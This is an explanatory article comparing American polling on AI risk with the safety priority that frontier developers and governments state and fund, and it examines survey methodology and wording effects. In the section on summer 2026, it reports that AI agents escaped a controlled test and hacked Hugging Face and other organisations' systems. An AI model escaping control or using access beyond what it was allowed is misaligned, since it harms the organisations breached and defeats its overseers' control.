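# Concern about AI safety and the priority it gets from developers and governments

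## What concern, stated priority and resources mean

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Most American adults tell pollsters that they worry about such harm, and the heads of several frontier developers have also said they do. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics say that the effort put into safety does not match the concern. Testing that claim requires comparing what people say in surveys with what companies and governments say and do.

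Two figures from September 2026 show why concern and resources are awkward to compare. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

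Subtracting the second number from the first to get a gap of 67 points is not meaningful, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of machine time at one company in one week. Even if every adult in the country were worried, it would not follow that Anthropic should give all its research computing to safety, and 6% of that computing might be far too little even if only 6% of adults were worried. Inferring the right share of computing from the share of worried people would also require knowing how worried they are, what they want done, what they would give up to have it done, and how much protection a given amount of computing provides.

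### Concern, salience, support and cost

Concern is the share of people who say they are worried about a harm when a survey asks them. Their answers are prompted, because the survey has already raised the subject. People who are worried about AI may also be hopeful about it, as the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests, so they do not necessarily oppose it.

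Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything else a person cares about, and whether it affects their vote. Someone can be sincerely afraid of AI and still choose a candidate based on rent. Election campaigns give some indirect evidence of salience. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), many candidates in the November 2026 midterms ran against data centers, and observers expect the new Democratic majorities in Congress to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda. AI was therefore a campaign issue, but how many votes it decided is unclear. A voter who dislikes a nearby data center may also have no opinion about whether people will keep control of advanced AI.

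Support for a policy is different again. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September 2026. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Respondents could rate both goals, and promoting innovation, as very important, so ratings of this kind show what people approve of but not which goal should give way when two conflict.

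Measuring the priority people give AI safety requires asking what they would give up for it. In a Quinnipiac question that included a trade-off, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is better evidence than a question that only asks for approval, but not everyone would see a slowdown as a loss. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too quickly, and most of them presumably wouldn't mind a slowdown and may want one. A harder test would name something the respondent stands to lose, such as a cheaper service, a medical treatment that arrives years later, or an economic lead over China.

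### What organisations say and what they do

A survey respondent can be concerned about AI safety in a sense that a company or government cannot. For these organisations, outsiders can instead observe stated and revealed priority. Stated priority is the importance an organisation says it gives to safety in its policies, pledges and speeches. Revealed priority is the importance shown by what it does with its staff, computing power, money, release dates or legal powers.

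Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a clear example of stated priority. The company sorts its aims into five "pillars", and the first is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. But putting an aim at the top of a list takes little effort. The use of scarce resources is more informative, because an engineer or a processor that works on safety is not working on something else.

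Staff are the simplest resource to consider. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Any such count depends on who qualifies. An engineer who teaches a commercial model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is doing safety work by most definitions, but may well work on a product team.

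Research compute, the computing power a developer uses for research and training rather than for serving customers, raises the same problem. Some projects make a model both safer and more useful. Soni notes that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, meaning research to make AI systems more powerful or useful. The published safety share is therefore a low estimate by Anthropic's definitions, and another company could report a higher share for identical projects by applying a looser rule. Outsiders depend on such choices because the developers hold the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how developers allocate their computing power.

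Delay is a third sign of priority. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. A pause slows a company in a race it wants to win, so it is stronger evidence than a speech. The evidence is still ambiguous, since a company may also pause to limit its legal exposure or repair a product. A promise to act counts only as a statement until the company keeps it, so Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators, which Ghaffary also describes, will become revealed priority only when the evaluators get access.

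A government's statements are its speeches and strategies, and its deeds are laws in force, powers to inspect or block a model, and budgets, including those of safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (the UK AI Security Institute is one). Governments can do more than their statements suggest. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the following month his administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risk and told one official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. Commissioning a report, however, is one of the easier things a government can do.

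### Two senses of "AI safety"

Researchers and developers mostly use "AI safety" narrowly, to mean preventing serious harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control. In surveys, the phrase often covers nearly anything that might go wrong with AI, including lost jobs, invaded privacy and biased decisions.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, had the polling firm YouGov question 2,000 adults in June 2018 for one of the first large American surveys on the subject. They published the results in January 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Each respondent considered five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) gives the full wording.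 The problems ranged from hiring software that discriminates to an accident in which AI in weapons or power grids fails and kills at least a tenth of humanity. On average, respondents rated every item between "somewhat important" and "very important". In a comment published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe took this to mean that the public cares about the entire field, from privacy to extreme risks.

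One item asked about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and its example of failure was a machine that physically harms people. Oddly, respondents rated this as more important than the accident that kills a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe infer that people rated the larger disaster lower because they thought it less likely. That seems right, if incomplete, and it means that an importance score partly reflects how likely respondents think the problem is.

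Broadly worded questions also create a practical problem, because people who give the same answer may want different policies. A call-centre worker who expects software to take her job and a programmer who expects companies to build systems that nobody can switch off may both agree that AI is bad for society, or that it is developing too fast. The worker might want retraining and income support, while the programmer might want tests that a model must pass before release. Money spent on one person's concern would do little to address the other's.

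An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos gives a rough idea of how common this is. As reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction also called AI bad for society, at least 24% of Americans, or about two in five of those who called it bad, did so without seeing that risk as high.

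### Who answers, and how far to trust the number

"The public" in this debate usually means Americans, and not always the same Americans. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls from September 2026 cover all adults. Other polls cover registered voters only. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a campaign group called the AI Policy Institute, covers 1,007 likely voters. Voters are older than adults in general, and age matters to the answers, though not in a stable direction. In 2018 older Americans rated nearly all of Zhang and Dafoe's problems as more important than younger ones did. In the October 2026 poll it was people under 30 who were most likely to call AI bad for society. (The questions differ, so this is not proof that the generations have swapped places.)

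A claim that "elites" worry more or less than the public is too vague to check unless we know which elites it refers to. The word can mean AI researchers, government officials, national-security professionals, or people with high incomes and good degrees, and these groups have different views. In 2018, 59% of Americans with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated the 13 problems as less important than other people did, but some of the most eminent living computer scientists have since warned of human extinction.

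A poll can measure the views of millions of people only if its sample is representative, meaning that the respondents resemble the population in the ways that affect their answers. The surest method is to choose people at random. AP-NORC draws on a panel built that way, and Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers. YouGov instead selects members of its own online panel to match the country's population. In 2018 it interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched census data on gender, age, race and education.

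Pollsters then weight the answers. If young women make up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each young woman's answers count double. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about. It won't help if, for instance, people who join web panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

The margin of error expresses how far chance alone might have moved a survey result. At the usual 95% level, if a pollster repeated the same survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, for which the formula gives 2.7 points. But the survey was weighted, so some people's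 answers count more than others'. The center puts the resulting "design effect" at 1.67, which means the 1,320 interviews provide about as much information as 790 unweighted ones, and the published margin is 3.48 points.

The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of 1,316 adults in May had a margin of error of 3.4 points, and a second Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of 963 registered voters in July had one of 4.1 points. Their results would have to differ by more than roughly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and even then the difference might come from polling registered voters instead of all adults. Margins of error also don't account for bad question wording or an unrepresentative panel.

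### How developers' own worry became public

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 12% of respondents expected the effects of "high-level machine intelligence" to be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction. The survey defined the term as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Far more respondents, 82%, agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management. Still, more supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%). Zhang and Dafoe described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive".

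On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

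From then on, people could judge the developers' efforts against the developers' own statements. Some doubted that those statements were sincere. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) considered whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful. The warning's text cannot settle that question. It states a priority but does not commit its signatories to any budget, delay or law.

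The sentence has also been used as a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares three groups' responses to the same wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Among 89 people at a March 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93% agreed before the talk began. Some of the difference may reflect the years between the surveys, but the people at the talk had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and only the YouGov sample was picked to resemble American voters.

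## How worried the public is, and about what

The best long-run measure of American worry about AI comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In the latest survey, from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults said they were more concerned, up from 37% in November 2021. Another 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

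Almost all of the rise came between December 2022, when the share was still 38%, and the start of August 2023, when it had reached 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so the jump coincides with the first months in which chatbots were widely known. A change in the question's wording can't explain the increase. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, but it was already using the present wording in December 2022, when concern was almost the same as in 2021.

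The question is about daily life, not disasters, and it measures the balance between excitement and concern. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the five years, so some of the change may be lost enthusiasm rather than new fear.

About two in five Americans are pessimistic about AI's overall effects when pollsters offer a neutral answer, and just over half are when they don't. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% thought the good and bad would be equal. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) has similar results from 1,330 adult citizens interviewed between February 17 and March 20. Looking ten years ahead, 42%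 expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one, with about a third in the middle. The September 2026 survey by Quinnipiac University Poll reported only two answers, with 53% saying AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives and 34% saying it would do more good than harm.

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed opinion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that other agents from large technology firms breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government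 agencies in the same months. In September OpenAI called off the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he feared that AI was on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, said the chance of that happening within a decade was more than 10%.

Many Americans were paying attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In the same poll, 39% said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. (Only 11% called the effect positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer.)

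It is tempting to credit the rise to the summer's events, but it may not be a rise at all. Suppose that the August poll also had 1,277 respondents and that both polls were simple random samples. The margin of error for the difference between them is then

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or about 3.8 points. The observed rise of 3 points is smaller than that, so chance alone could have produced it. Weighting would make the margin wider still. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a rise of this size to clear the margin. On the other hand, the same arithmetic means that the true rise could have been 6 points, so the two polls don't show that opinion stood still either.

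Quinnipiac also asked the same question before and after the break-ins. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The larger change came earlier, with a rise of 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

Answers about the pace of AI don't show a jump either. In February, 63% of adults in the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues said that AI was advancing too quickly. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said that it was moving too fast, and in the AP-NORC poll of September 24 to 28, 64% did. Pew let respondents say that they were not sure, and 16% did, so the three figures are not strictly comparable. But if the summer had alarmed a large part of the public, the September figure would probably not be lower than the May one. Some of the unease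 in these answers also has little to do with AI. Ipsos found that 66% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but 80% had said the same in September 2025 about the world in general.

The best evidence on how stable opinion was before the break-ins comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which re-interviewed 1,241 of its spring respondents between June 16 and July 19, just before OpenAI's disclosure. In the full samples, the share expecting AI to be bad for the United States fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4, so there was no clear change. The surveys could detect a large shift, because over the same four months they showed opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rising from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

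Individual answers changed more than the averages did. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the second answers could be predicted perfectly from the first. Quite a few people must have become more hopeful or more gloomy in those months, or answered without much thought, and the changes largely cancelled out.

Surveys differ on whether worry about AI is rising. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Most of the other evidence is closer to Fox's.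 Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI became more negative in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, and YouGov described concerns as rising quickly in September.

Together, the polls suggest that American opinion turned against AI in the first half of 2023, grew more negative on some measures between 2025 and early 2026, and had not shifted sharply again by the end of September. The break-ins may have only confirmed what worried people already thought. They may also have had little to do with what most people think of when a pollster asks about AI.

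### Jobs, privacy, misuse and extinction

Annenberg's summer survey covered how people expected AI to affect six areas of life. The share expecting harm was highest for personal privacy and data security (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%), the accuracy of online news (51%), the environment (48%) and education (40%). Of seven further areas in the spring survey, medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. But when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March about reading medical scans, 81% wanted an AI and a human together, and only 3% were content with AI alone.

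Annenberg's 13 areas did not include loss of control or extinction. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 comes closer to a full comparison. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71% of 4,446 adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% said it would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), a Reuters story on the same poll, adds that 77% worried about its use to stir up political chaos, about two-thirds that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% about the electricity it needs. A majority held each of these five worries, and only 16 points separated the most common from the least common. People who are uneasy about AI seem to agree with most of the worries a pollster lists, so the exact order is less informative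 than it looks.

Political harm also ranked high in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which first included questions specific to AI in April 2026. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the survey, gives the results for 1,221 adults. Of these, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, about the same as the 51.8% who feared that someone they love would become seriously ill. More people feared corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%).

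Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer worry about losing their own. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Among employed people in Annenberg's spring survey, 41% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. The first question was about a forecast and the other two were about fears, but the pattern is plausible because people can expect a bad labour market and still think their own work is safe.

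Misuse worries more people than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. The poll followed a summer in which agents had done some harm without instructions, so the greater concern about humans is fairly robust. Voters surveyed by the Foundation for American Innovation likewise leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control as the bigger concern.

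People who worry most about one risk from AI may also worry about others. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator* (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). Similarly, most adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise both human control and workers.

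Fear of extinction is the hardest to measure. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% of adults concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In May 2023, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, 2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. But in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an opinion magazine, between May 29 and June 3, 2026, only 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A YouGov survey about technology in general found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy.

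These figures are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Most Americans regard extinction as a possibility worth worrying about, and roughly a quarter to a third expect it or rate the risk as high. The 2023 and 2026 majorities differ by 12 points, but one question was about belief and the other about concern, so the difference isn't evidence of growing alarm. Answers to a question that YouGov has repeated are better evidence of change. In 2025 the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from its March level, even as fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

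### Age, party and gender

The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, but concern has risen in some age groups and fallen in others. The table gives the percentage for each age group, from McClain and Park.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 47 |
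| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 51 | 52 |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in two years, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by 9 points. Each age group has a larger margin of error than the whole sample, but the change among the young is too big to dismiss, and other pollsters have found it too. Gallup's 2026 decline was clearest among young adults, and in Fox's two-year comparison, worry rose faster among voters under 30 (up 13 points) than among voters as a whole.

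Whether the young or the old worry more depends on the question. In Pew's series, people of 65 and over are the most concerned group. In Annenberg's summer survey they were the least pessimistic, with 30% expecting AI to be bad for the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. This is probably because so few older people are excited about AI (only 4% told Pew they were more excited than concerned) that even mild worry is enough to outweigh their excitement.

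Concern about work explains young adults' pessimism about AI better than unfamiliarity does. Among adults under 30, 73% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024, and they have most of their careers ahead of them. In the Annenberg data, people who had not used AI in the past month were much more pessimistic (54%) than heavy users (29%), but young adults are pessimistic even though they use AI more than pensioners do.

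Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI from 2021 onwards, but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In more recent polls, Democrats are more worried. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

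Some of this probably reflects who is in the White House. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The parties' views of companies have also diverged, though less. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly; by February 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did. Still, most Republicans are worried on most of these measures, and AI remains less partisan than other issues. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest of the eight, and about 75 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

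Figures for small groups can be unreliable. In Annenberg's press release about the spring survey, 72% of independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the figure is 61% in the fuller tables that the center published for the same survey in August. The tables count people who gave no party as independents. Even this combined group had only 162 people, so the margin of error is around 10 points.

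Fox found that women were more likely than men to want AI developed slowly, with mothers among the most cautious. It also found that worry had risen by 9 points among women in two years, compared with 7 among all voters. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, men and women were about equally likely to fear that AI would put someone in their household out of work.

### How people judge companies and the government

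In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent the technology from seriously harming society. In the Quinnipiac University Poll that month, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not trust them much, and only 3% trusted them a lot. These leaders have issued warnings and called for a slowdown themselves, but this has not earned them much public trust.

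Opinions of the government are hardly better. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of adults thought it had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The share answering "too little" was 65% in the spring, a difference within the margin of error. At that time, the view was most common among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, at 83%, but 43% of those who expected a very positive effect also held it.

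Most people doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that it could do so effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Pointer reports that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

Wanting more regulation from a government that one doesn't trust to regulate isn't contradictory, since its failure to act may be the reason for the distrust. It does mean that "too little" is a complaint about the present and not support for a particular plan. When Annenberg asked in the spring which level of government should lead, 52% said the federal government and 15% the states, but a third didn't know. Uncertainty was just as common in a national survey that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites, where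 41% said that federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far. More than a third were unsure. (HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI.)

In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

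### Worry in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In June 2025, 50% of them were more concerned than excited about it, a larger share than in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

Trust in regulators varies at least as much. In Stanford HAI's figures, it averaged 54% across the countries compared and was highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People who trust their regulators may worry less about AI because they expect someone to deal with the problems. But people in some countries could equally be more relaxed about both the technology and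 the rules because they expect more economic benefit from AI. Comparing national averages can't separate these explanations.

Australian opinion is closer to that in the United States. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds of Australians said that AI was moving too fast, and their main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The sponsor campaigns on the issue and overstates one result in its summary, where it writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, although its own figure is 46%.

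Global averages of this kind are also hard to compare over time. In the annual AI Monitor survey (Ipsos, 2026), 54% of people said that products using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected this in the next three to five. Ipsos has changed the set of countries it polls between editions, which may be the only reason the average rises or falls.

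## How question wording and competing issues change the picture

The share of people who say they are worried about AI depends partly on how a pollster asks. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. When asked about its effect on themselves, 50% called it good and 49% bad, as The Pulse of NH reports. People may well mean both answers, since someone can like using a chatbot and dislike what chatbots are doing to schools. But headlines based on one result or the other would give very different impressions.

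The differences get larger when a question makes people choose between two things they value, or between AI and everything else they care about. These answers are a better guide to priority than answers about worry.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. No more than 8% disagreed with any one statement.

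There are several reasons not to read these figures as a measure of priority. One is that some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, particularly if they haven't thought about the subject before. An example comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in AI development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 52% of the respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

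Lists have a similar effect. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports that a majority of Americans were concerned about every item on a list of possible AI harms, from cyberattacks to higher energy costs. When respondents could pick only two, no item reached half. The most common choice, at 44%, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. A list also reminds people of harms they might not have mentioned.

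The third reason is that respondents could agree without giving anything up. The question about an off switch left out how the switch would work, who would control it, and what a company or its customers would lose if someone used it. Respondents had little obvious reason to say no, and only 6% did. A voter who considers loss of control the country's most important issue gives the same answer as one who has never thought about it and finds off switches sensible.

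Even so, respondents to the AP-NORC poll rated some goals higher than others. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could have given every goal a high rating, but many did not, so the 30-point difference between control and innovation is better evidence of what people value than the 80% alone.

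Support for a proposal also depends on what the pollster offers instead. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The survey also asked twice about a ban on local data centers, with the ban worded identically each time. Support was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included rules. About a fifth of these voters would therefore support the ban only if the alternative had no AI rules, and a pollster who asked just the first question would have overestimated how many people wanted a ban for its own sake.

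### Whether the sponsor matters

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for stricter control of AI, so their polls may exaggerate support for it. A sponsor can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, the background information and the numbers that go in the title.

Where independent pollsters have asked something similar, the campaign groups' results are close to theirs. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited. In Pew's survey later the same month, the figures were 52% and 9%. Concern therefore led by 38 points in the institute's survey and by 43 points in Pew's. Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", attracted more people than the institute's "totally neutral", which probably explains much of the difference.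 Agreement with the institute's statements about control was 82% to 86%, only a little above AP-NORC's eight in ten, even though AP-NORC asked how important the goal was and not just whether people agreed with it.

Two sponsors with opposing interests got nearly the same results when they asked about AI rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in technological competition with other countries, commissioned a Gallup survey that asked whether the government should keep its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose mandatory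 standards and 8% chose no regulation.

Sponsorship seems to matter more in the choice of question. The institute's option with standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from escaping human control, while its no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would defend the no-regulation option as described. But the institute also publishes its less impressive results, including 59% support for federal national-security testing of the most capable models.

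In the Future of Life Institute's poll, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents could support both, so these figures don't show which they would choose. When Quinnipiac made people choose in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop and 47% preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in its September poll wanted AI stopped completely. The lower support for stopping AI is more likely due to the question format than to the year between these surveys and Bryson Gillette's, because that year gave people more reasons to want a pause.

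Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey had also read more about AI than an ordinary voter has. Before rating its benefits and risks, they read descriptions of "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI". The second said many researchers believe the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks. The material was not one-sided, since both descriptions mentioned benefits, and 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop Expert-level AI. But the answers come from people who had just spent several minutes thinking about superhuman machines. The rest of the public might agree with them after doing the same, but most people haven't.

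How pollsters find their respondents may be a bigger problem than who pays for the poll. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join, and found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's randomly recruited panel, the figures were 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for the oldest group. The gap between young and old was therefore 32 points in one poll and 4 in the other. The polls used different age bands and middle answer options, but the discrepancy is much larger than any that the sponsor's preferences seem to have caused. Claims about young voters based on the institute's poll should be treated cautiously.

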